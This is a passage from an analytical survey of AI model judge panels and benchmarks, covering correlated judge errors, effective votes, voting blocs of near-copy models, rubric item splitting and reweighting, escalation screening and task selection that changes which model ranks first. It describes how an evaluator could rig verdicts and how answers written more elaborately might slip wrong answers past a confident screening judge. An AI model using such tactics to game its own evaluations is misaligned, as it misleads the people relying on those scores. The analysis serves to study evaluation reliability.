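| 0 | 3 | 78% | 9 | 90% | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 74% | 3.5 | 78% | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 72% | 2.2 | 74% | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.2, nine judges do only as well as three independent ones. The stock study found a correlation of 0.96 among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which makes their three votes the equivalent of 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right on 59.9 percent of calls, compared with the 64.9 percent that independent voting would have given.

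### Nine judges, then thirty-two

Kohli tested nine models as judges, from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third dataset, they chose the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge counted as wrong if its answer differed from the most common human label.

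| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine is right | Best single judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted 94 percent accuracy on MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. A panel of five had 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four judges raised this to only 2.18. Asking all nine to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

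To get these figures, Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of zeros and ones, calculated the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges and put the average into the formula. For MNLI this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a ceiling of 2.56. A second method, which does not assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gives 2.16.

The calculation is sound, but the correlation has two possible causes. The models may share a flaw, or some items may be so ambiguous that any sensible judge would often miss the most common label. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. Ten random human labels per item amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, even though the labels for any given item were drawn independently. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the shortfall, but not all of it, because the models had only 2.67 effective votes even on the MNLI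 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three datasets with 32 models from ten providers. Most of the models were newer, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges had on every dataset.

Li and colleagues note that counting errors discards information. If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent over three labels, a judge who picks the second label and one who picks the third are equally wrong, though people choose the second label much more often. They therefore also estimated how many randomly drawn human labels would reproduce the full split as accurately as the panel did, and found 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4. Matching the variety in how the judges departed from the human split took 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. The effective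 number of votes from 32 judges thus depends on what the panel is for, but it is far below 32 by every measure. For reproducing the full split, extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models gives no more than 4.0.

### Repeated votes and repeated errors

Evaluators sometimes enlarge a panel by asking one model several times. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models cast votes on behalf of individual people, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the people, so the extra runs could not correct its errors in those cases.

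Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, drew one, three and five votes from the smallest of their Qwen3 models on 419 deliberately misleading comparisons. Its accuracy was 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 percent, respectively. These figures prove little by themselves, because combining independent votes from a judge that is right less than half the time should lower accuracy (to 43.1 percent with five votes). The measured correlations, 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

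Better judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers, for which the better answer was known:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
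| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models had the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority, so an evaluator should not choose a panel by its effective votes alone. Ties, which counted as wrong, also lowered the accuracy of the first panel's majority. The second panel's majority was only slightly more accurate than its average member. In Han and Kim's tests, the majority of all five judges reliably matched the human preference on 20 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so on 22.

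Even a different kind of system may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. Jev and Decider return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. From each of seven sets of tasks, Rao and Callison-Burch took each system's 12 most confident errors, 84 per system.

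When Jev was wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts, although only 50 percent would be expected from their usual answering habits. For the Decider, the figures were 87 and 48 percent. A panel that took the median of the three models' answers made 82 of Jev's 84 errors and 73 of the Decider's. The panel was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

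Some of these errors are debatable. Human graders had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that have several grades. In one case, the task was to decide whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but no fact was given. The human graders answered yes, while Jev and all three language models answered no.

### When a larger panel does help

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found large gains from small mixed panels. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. The panel members were Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each member solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the panel's most common answer determined which solution to select.

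| Benchmark | Most common of the 12 answers | Panel's selection | Best possible selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The gain on AIME 2024 is six of only 30 problems, but the gain on OlympiadBench's 674 problems is also statistically significant, while the gain on GPQA is not.

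Liu attributes the success to less correlated errors, but the average correlation between models from different families was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's study. By the formula, Liu's four models have 1.7 effective votes. The kind of answer explains much of the difference between the two studies. On an open mathematics problem, two models that correctly answer 42 outvote three that answer 17, 23 and 90. On a yes-or-no question, the three wrong models would all give the same answer and win. The effective number of votes measures whether judges tend to be wrong on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer.

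Liu's model includes this second factor. If a judge who errs gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability *s*, then all *M* judges agree on that answer with probability *s*ᴹ times the probability that all of them err. Liu calls this probability the *shared-error floor*, because agreement cannot reveal such errors. On a yes-or-no question, *s* is 1. The measured floor was zero on AIME, 3.0 percent on GPQA and 14.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5 percent of the time on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, but only 70 percent on MMLU-Pro.

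Multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option are hard for a panel. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

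Kohli asks whether a panel beats its best member, whereas Liu asks whether it beats repeated answers from one model. Liu accepts that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. But finding the strongest member requires known correct answers to check against, and without them a panel may be the safer choice.

*VoirDire* (2026), which calibrates judges before combining their verdicts, also found that larger panels helped. Going from two to 20 judges raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10.1 percentage points on six yes-or-no and preference tasks. The comparison starts from only two judges, so it does not show that most of the gain came from the later additions.

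### Three near-copies on a panel of five

Adding a near-copy of a judge already on the panel brings little new information, but it still adds a full vote. Suppose five judges are each right 70 percent of the time, and three of them always vote alike while the others vote independently. Those three decide every case, so the panel is right only 70 percent of the time. Removing two of them leaves three independent judges and raises the panel's accuracy to 78 percent.

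The average correlation does not reveal such a voting bloc. Here three of the ten pairs of judges have a correlation of 1 and the other seven have 0, so *r* is 0.3. The formula therefore gives 2.3 effective votes, even though the bloc's shared vote alone decides the outcome.

Near-copies also make control easier, because the chair only has to find one judge whose views she generally likes, rather than several whose answers combine in the right way. On a panel of five, that judge and two copies form a majority that decides every question, including questions nobody has written yet. If Zoe added two judges who shared all of Bill's opinions, a question-by-question majority would accept the evidence, call the money trivial and acquit Don. Bill would in effect be a dictator under an ordinary majority rule, and the verdict would be free of contradictions because it would be his own judgment set.

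Even imperfect copies can help the chair's favorite judge win. On a five-judge panel that decides by majority vote, two near-copies might each agree with the favorite 90 percent of the time, while the other two judges each agree with it half the time. If they all vote independently of one another, the favorite's answer wins 95 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if all four colleagues agreed with it only half the time. Under a unanimity rule, adding exact copies has no effect, because they accept and reject the same items as the original.

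Hossain and colleagues found signs of such blocs in ordinary data. In 104 of 319 pairs of answers where their ten-judge panel's majority was wrong, removing one cluster of correlated judges made it correct. This count leaves out any correct majorities that the removal would have overturned. They also showed that repeated votes can make a result look more certain than it is. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one side's lead was statistically significant only if every judge's vote counted as separate evidence.

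A model's developer does not reliably predict which other models it will vote with. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. *AURA-Eval* (2026) found some benefit from variety, since the best two of its ten possible trios each combined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Even so, a chair could assemble a voting bloc from several companies' models that looks diverse to an outsider.

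### Choosing and weighting judges by their dependence

An evaluator who knows the correct answers to some questions can measure which judges err together and choose the panel accordingly. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 models on four datasets. The five or seven most accurate models never formed the best panel. In every case, replacing one or two of them could make the panel 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and 25 to 56 percent more diverse by the broadest measure used. The replaced models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

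*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) warns that prioritizing diversity can let in weak models that lower the panel's performance. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that weighting models equally works best when they are similarly strong and succeed on different questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) recommends pairing judges with opposite biases, such as one that favors the first answer and one that favors the second. In its simulation, this pair had a smaller error than the other pairs (0.082 against 0.110 and 0.130), and adding a third judge did not help. But one of the biased judges had a slightly smaller error alone (0.078).

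Another approach is to keep all the judges and weight their votes. Kohli tried weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates judges' error rates without correct answers. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on one dataset but made the panel less accurate on another. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have raised accuracy on SNLI from 77.7 to 84.2 percent, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong.

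Weighting judges without knowing the correct answers is riskier when some of them may form a bloc. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if a single common factor explains all the correlation between judges, a judge's average agreement with the others is nearly proportional to its reliability. Near-copies violate that assumption. Suppose a panel of five includes three near-copies that correlate at 0.9 with one another, while every other pair correlates at 0.3. Each copy then has an average correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the panel, and each of the other two judges has 0.3. Weighting by agreement would give each copy twice as much weight as either of the other two judges, when it should get less than they do.

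*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges and gives less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together. It proves that weighting judges as if they were independent can remain inferior even with unlimited judges. *CARE* (2026) models features that may sway several judges at once, such as an answer's length or style. Its combined scores were more accurate than those from majority voting or simple averaging.

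Hossain and colleagues had less success with two rules that discount agreement within correlated groups when deciding which majority verdicts to trust. On eight sets of factual claims, neither rule was more precise than a plain majority. They recommend using about 100 trusted examples to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. Whoever picks those examples can also influence how much each judge's vote counts, without adding or removing judges.

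## How do the criteria and cases given to a model panel shape its verdict?

Before a model panel votes, someone chooses the criteria it applies and the cases it evaluates. Either choice can change the result even if the judges stay the same.

The criteria are often a *rubric*, a list of items that are each worth some points. A judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and a program adds up the points. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) write the usual score as Σ*w*ⱼ*G*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the number of points for item *j*, and *G*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The items are the panel's agenda, and whoever writes them acts as the chair.

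### Dropping, splitting and reweighting

In this invented example, a panel scores two answers to a question about a medicine:

| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the right dose | 3 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | no |
| Warns about side effects | 2 | no | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | no | yes |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Answer A wins by 5 points to 4. If the chair drops the item about plain language, B wins by 4 to 3. B also wins if the chair keeps that item but cuts it to half a point.

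The chair could instead split the item about side effects into one about drowsiness and one about nausea. If each is worth 2 points and B mentions both, B wins by 6 to 5. This works like repeating a question under the Kemeny rule. If the two new items share the original 2 points, A still wins.

Splitting an item can change a response's score even when the total number of points stays fixed. Suppose the original 2-point item accepts a warning about drowsiness *or* nausea, and B mentions only drowsiness. B earns 2 points on that item, but only 1 if it is split into two 1-point items, one for each warning.

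Merging all the items into one question, such as "Which answer is better?", leaves each judge to decide how much each item counts. A judge that gives the most weight to warnings may choose B, and another that gives the most weight to the dose may choose A. The rubric no longer settles which of them is right, so the verdict depends more on which models are on the panel.

### Measured effects on scores and rankings

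Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split real items worth *P* points with *N* parts into *N* items worth *P*/*N* each, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting lowers the score of an answer that meets only one part of an "at least one of" item and raises the score of an answer that meets only some parts of an "all of" item.

The scores moved as predicted on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 items written by physicians. Splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points in the conversations that had them, and splitting "all of" items raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had those. A judge that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved both kinds in the same direction. On a mental health benchmark, splitting raised most models' scores, because more than half of its "at least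 one of" items deduct points for bad behavior.

Splitting every bundled item lowered all six models' scores on HealthBench Professional by between 0.6 and 2.9 points but left their order the same. Bundling, like the choice of judges, can therefore move a model across a pass mark without changing the ranking.

Other changes to rubrics have also left rankings mostly intact:

- *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, tried three other scales of points and also tripled the weight of one category at a time. No model moved by more than one place.
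- *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that the seven parts of its rubric that carry 90 of the 100 points give the same ranking as the full rubric.
- *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) ranked systems that reorder search results. The original rubric clearly separated 76 of the 91 pairs of systems, and none of these pairs changed order under 59 other combinations of rubric and instructions that still measured relevance.

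None of these experiments searched for the selection of items that would most help a particular model, so they don't measure what a hostile chair could achieve. A rough calculation suggests that close contests are vulnerable. On *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations by Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini meets 84.8 percent of 8,408 items and Gemini 3 Pro meets 83.8 percent, a difference of about 84 items. A chair who knew every verdict could reverse their order by deleting slightly more than 84 of the items that only GPT-5 Mini meets, or about 1 percent of the rubric.

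Many individual verdicts can also change while the overall score stays nearly the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, first with broad criteria that included helpfulness and creativity, and then with criteria that put accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9 percent of prompts, but the overall score moved by only half a point because the changes mostly canceled out. Most of the changes were noise, since repeating the same setup altered about 20 percent of outcomes. Three identical runs would have placed one of the models 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28. A chair who repeats an evaluation and publishes the best run could therefore move a model up several places without changing the criteria.

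### Item-by-item and overall judging

Malaquias Junior and colleagues also compared item-by-item judging with a single overall score by having three judges from different companies grade 16 models both ways. The researchers then removed 34.9 percent of the items, including those that every model met, those that none met, and those on which a judge's answer changed between runs.

| Method | Models with the same rank under the two judges who differed most | Average gap between neighboring models |
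|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| All 12,920 items | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| The remaining 8,408 items | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

They conclude that breaking up the judgment matters more than which model judges. The filter helped to produce the striking agreement, because one of its rules removed items that the two best models failed and the worst model met, and such items contradict the existing ranking. The gaps also widened mostly because there were fewer items. Removing 34.9 percent of the items would widen every gap by 54 percent if all the models had done equally well on the removed items, and the actual increase was 47 percent.

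A shared rubric also shifts control over the verdict from the judges to whoever writes the rubric. GPT-5.2 wrote the items after reading three sample answers, including its own, and then came first under all three judges. It may well have been the best model, since two of the three judges also ranked it first when they gave overall scores. But if the items favored its style, they would have biased all the judges in the same direction, and the judges would still have agreed with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics increased model judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people.

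A judge's overall verdict may have little to do with the stated criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring the connection with *R*², the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that a regression on its own scores on the rubric items explains. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. The regression allows for any weights and for interactions between pairs of items, so unusual weights can't explain the low value. The unexplained variation may come from noise, bias or a real merit that the rubric leaves out.

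Item-by-item judging would have a stronger case if it agreed more closely with experts. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, had a model divide legal answers into separate points, label each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and list what was missing. On a company's own contracts, the resulting relevance scores correlated at 0.37 with lawyers' scores, compared with 0.05 or less for two standard model-judge metrics. On public contracts, the correlation was again higher than for the other two metrics, but the scores matched the lawyers' exact grades less often. This is only indirect evidence for dividing answers into points, because the three methods also differ in other ways.

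### When one item changes the answer to another

Model judges that read several items at once often violate the formal theory's assumption that opinions stay fixed when the agenda changes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' answers to each item alone with their answers to the same items in a list. On medical conversations with up to ten items each, Qwen3-32B gave the same answer 88.7 percent of the time, but all its answers stayed the same in just 36 percent of conversations. Repeating an evaluation with a different random seed changed at most 2 percent of answers, so random variation cannot explain the difference.

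The researchers also tested other changes on scientific questions, where judges gave each item a score from 0 to 4:

- *More items.* Qwen3-32B's scores differed from those it gave to each item alone by 0.20 points on average with two items and 0.36 with eight.
- *A different order.* Qwen3-14B kept all its scores in only 26 percent of cases.
- *Unrelated items.* After the researchers added items from other conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its original scores in only 20 percent of cases.

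These results weaken the protection that voting rules can offer, because even question-by-question majority protects an answer from added questions only if the judges' own answers stay the same. If a panel accepts an item by two votes to one, and an extra item makes one supporter change its answer, the majority changes too. Agenda separable rules have the same weakness when the extra item is unrelated. The study tested judges one at a time, so it doesn't show how often a panel's majority would change.

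Asking about each item in a separate call removes this influence but costs more. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires that the score on one item not depend on the others. Even if the items are written to be independent, their scores can still affect one another when the judge reads them together. *Prosa* sends each judge the whole list at once, so a verdict on one item could depend on the others.

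Having a model judge each item separately does not always give better answers. In the interference study, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3 percent of medical items when it read them together and 72.9 percent when it read them one at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured accuracy against human labels instead. For research reports, putting several items in one call had small and mixed effects on accuracy. For records of coding agents' work, which were about seven times longer, all six models became less accurate with four or five items per call, often by more than 10 percentage points.

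Similar scores on different items may come from a *halo effect*, in which a judge's general impression affects every score, so they do not prove that one item influenced another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in 12 models that graded essays and found that whether they showed more of it than human raters depended on the statistical method. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two models separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did.

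Some judges have the opposite problem and barely respond when an item changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria while keeping the answers the same. The verdict changed in only 16.8 percent of cases with Gemma and 32.2 percent with Llama. An answer can fail both versions of some criteria, for example if it neither recommends a drug nor advises against it, so even a perfect judge might not have changed its verdict every time. Still, a chair who rewrites the criteria for such a judge may do little to change its verdicts.

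### Which cases reach the panel

To save money, an evaluator can have a cheap judge screen every case and *escalate* only some of them to the panel. The panel cannot correct a mistake in a case it never sees, so the screening rule limits what even a perfect panel can achieve. Suppose, in another invented example, that the first judge wrongly passes 60 bad answers and wrongly fails 40 good ones:

| Cases sent to the panel | Errors the panel can correct | Errors it never sees |
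|---|---|---|
| Everything the first judge failed | 40 good answers that failed | 60 bad answers that passed |
| Everything the first judge passed | 60 bad answers that passed | 40 good answers that failed |
| Cases where the first judge was unsure | errors of both kinds made with low confidence | errors of both kinds made with high confidence |

A chair who wants a high pass rate would choose the first rule, which looks like a fair right of appeal.

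Screening by confidence is more even-handed. A first judge decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to the panel. The panel decides those remaining cases with or without screening, so only the cases the first judge keeps can change overall accuracy. Compared with sending every case to the panel, accuracy changes by *k*, the share of cases kept, times the difference between the first judge's accuracy and the panel's on those cases. Screening therefore improves accuracy only if the first judge is more accurate than the panel on the cases it keeps.

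Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a system in which Jev judged first and escalated a pair of answers to GPT-6 Astra when its confidence fell below a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, Jev escalated 31 percent, and the combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41 percent of the cost. On two harder sets of tasks, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the system had to escalate 74 percent of pairs to match GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. On a larger set of judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price.

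Jev was right on 94.7 percent of the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, and GPT-6 was right on 94.4 percent of them. If a rule kept all these items with Jev, about 200 of its errors would never reach the second judge. But GPT-6 made about 210 errors on the same items, so escalating them would not have improved overall accuracy.

Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. A contestant who knew about the screen might therefore try to get weak answers past it by writing them more elaborately, though the study did not test this.

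Escalation also fails if the second judge makes the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeat most of Jev's confident errors. They used recorded verdicts to simulate escalation from Jev to three cheaper models. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points of accuracy. When they chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the combination did worse than the best single judge on six of nine sets of tasks. It still matched the best language model for less than half the price on seven of the nine.

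In both studies, the uncertain cases went to a single model rather than a panel, so the results apply to panels only by analogy. Neither study tested a chair who sets the escalation threshold to favor one contestant. An evaluator could check for such manipulation by also sending the panel a random sample of the cases that the first judge settled with confidence.

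## Does the choice of benchmark tasks decide which model ranks first?

A benchmark usually combines results on several *tasks*, such as a set of coding problems and a set of law questions, into one ranking of models. Whoever picks the tasks can influence which model comes first, even if the grading is perfect. The formal theory fits this situation in two ways.

In the first, each task ranks the models by their scores and so takes the place of a judge. The questions on the agenda are which model in each pair is better, and choosing tasks amounts to choosing judges. Several results carry over:

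- For two models, the margin arithmetic gives the number of tasks a chair must add or drop to change the majority.
- With three or more models, Arrow's theorem applies, so a method that always produces a full ranking and satisfies independence and unanimity must let a single task dictate the result.
- Ranking models by their average place is the Borda rule, so finding a few extra tasks that put a favorite first is NP-hard in general. But eight tasks allow only 255 selections, and a computer can try them all.
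- Tasks that test nearly the same thing form a voting bloc, like near-copies of a judge.

The theory of insincere voting does not apply to benchmark tasks, because a task has no preferences that could differ from the ranking it produces. Training a model on a task's test questions is a counterpart to bribery, because the developer who does it changes how that task ranks the models.

If someone instead wants to know which model is better at each task, the tasks are the agenda, and the judges are the people or models that grade the answers. Dropping the coding task doesn't change which model is better at law. But it can change the overall winner, which is a conclusion drawn from the separate results, just as Zoe can change Don's verdict by changing the premises. Dietrich's impossibility theorems assume at least three judges, so they don't cover tasks graded with a single answer key.

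### Two models and five tasks

In this invented example, two models have taken the same five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 65 | 73.4 |
| Model Y | 60 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 70 | 71.6 |
| X's lead | +30 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −5 | +1.8 |

Y scores higher than X on four of the five tasks, but X has the higher average. This is because X leads by 30 points on the first task, while Y's four leads add up to only 21.

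There are 31 ways to select one or more of these tasks. X has the higher average in all 16 selections that include task 1, and Y has it in the other 15, so a chair can decide which model ranks first by including or excluding that task. If the models are ranked by the number of tasks they win, Y ranks first in 26 selections, the models tie in four, and X ranks first only when task 1 is the only task selected.

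The chair can also keep task 1 and change its weight. If the other four tasks share the remaining weight equally, X leads only when task 1 counts for more than about 15 percent of the total, compared with 20 percent under equal weighting.

Three common methods respond differently to changes in the comparison:

| Change | Average score | Average rank (lower is better) | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
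| None | X, 73.4 to 71.6 | Y, 1.2 to 1.8 | Y, 4 tasks to 1 |
| Drop task 1 | Y, 74.5 to 69.25 | Y, 1 to 2 | Y, 4 to 0 |
| Split task 1 into two similar tasks | X, 76.2 to 69.7 | Y, 1.33 to 1.67 | Y, 4 to 2 |
| Rescale tasks 2 to 5 so that guessing scores zero | Y, 51.2 to 48.8 | Y, 1.2 to 1.8 | Y, 4 to 1 |
| Four weaker models enter | X, 73.4 to 71.6 | X, 1.8 to 2.0 | Y, 4 to 1 |

Averaging depends on the scale of the scores. The fourth row covers the case where tasks 2 to 5 consist of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gets 50 percent. Rescaling those scores so that 50 percent becomes zero and 100 percent stays at 100 doubles every gap between the models on those tasks, which puts Y ahead. The other two methods use only the order of the models on each task, so rescaling doesn't change their results.

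A model's average rank depends on which other models are included. In the last row, the four added models score between 60 and 90 on task 1 and below both X and Y on every other task. Y drops from second to sixth place on task 1, so X moves ahead of Y in average rank although neither model's scores have changed.

Pairwise majority compares X and Y without considering other models, and overturning its result takes more duplicated tasks. Three more copies of task 1 would produce a tie, and a fourth would put X ahead. But this method treats a 30-point lead the same as a 5-point one. Someone who mostly needs a model for the work in task 1 has good reason to prefer X.

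*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) similarly criticizes the usual practice of ranking by mean score and proposes rules from voting theory instead. The chair then also has to decide which rule to use.

### Contradictory rankings

With three or more models, pairwise majority can contradict itself. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in a benchmark that records the accuracy and efficiency of 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. Here the judges are metrics rather than tasks, and shorter times and answers count as better. These are the results for formal logic:

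| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A chair who compares two of them first, and then compares the winner with the third, can make any of the three win by choosing the first pair.

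Average rank avoids such cycles, but adding a model can change the order of the others. On another subject, Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so Claude dropped one place on speed. This moved Claude to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

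Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and reversals of this kind in 44. They searched for combinations of metrics or models that would produce these problems, so the figures show how often the problems are possible, and ordinary rankings have them less often.

The same study looked for conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be placed along a line, perhaps from fastest to most accurate, so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority comparisons are then consistent, for the same reason as on the bank board's nested agenda. Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, 1,426 met this condition on all 57 subjects.

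When the condition is met, the chair can still influence the ranking. With an odd number of metrics, the winner is the model that the median metric ranks first. A chair who adds two more measures of speed can move the median toward the faster models without creating a contradiction.

### How much task selection has changed real rankings

In the classic study of task selection, *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and recalculated the averages for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 selections disagreed with one another on the order of the top three.

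Many of these models were variations on one design, differing in details such as how the network's initial values were set. Such models tend to have similar scores, so small changes can reorder them. The study is therefore better evidence about models of similar ability than about models that differ widely.

Dehghani and colleagues also argue that averaging favors well-rounded models, because one bad result can keep a model from ranking first. But averaging can also favor an uneven model, as in the five-task example, where X wins because of one very good result. Dehghani and colleagues describe a more direct form of control in fields without standard benchmarks, such as recommender systems, where researchers can choose tasks and evaluation methods that suit their own model.

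A benchmark could avoid this instability by using tasks that all rank the models alike, but then the extra tasks would tell nobody anything new. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*, studied this problem by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They distinguished *cardinal* benchmarks, which combine scores, from *ordinal* ones, which combine rankings. For each benchmark they measured two things:

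- *Diversity* is how much the tasks disagree about the ranking of the models.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the overall ranking responds to changes that should not matter. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), the software for these measurements, gives the examples of adding weak models and changing a metric in an irrelevant way.

Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The five-task example would suggest this, since if X led on every task, no selection or weighting could put Y ahead on the average. The chair can exploit disagreement between tasks, but that disagreement is also the reason for having several tasks.

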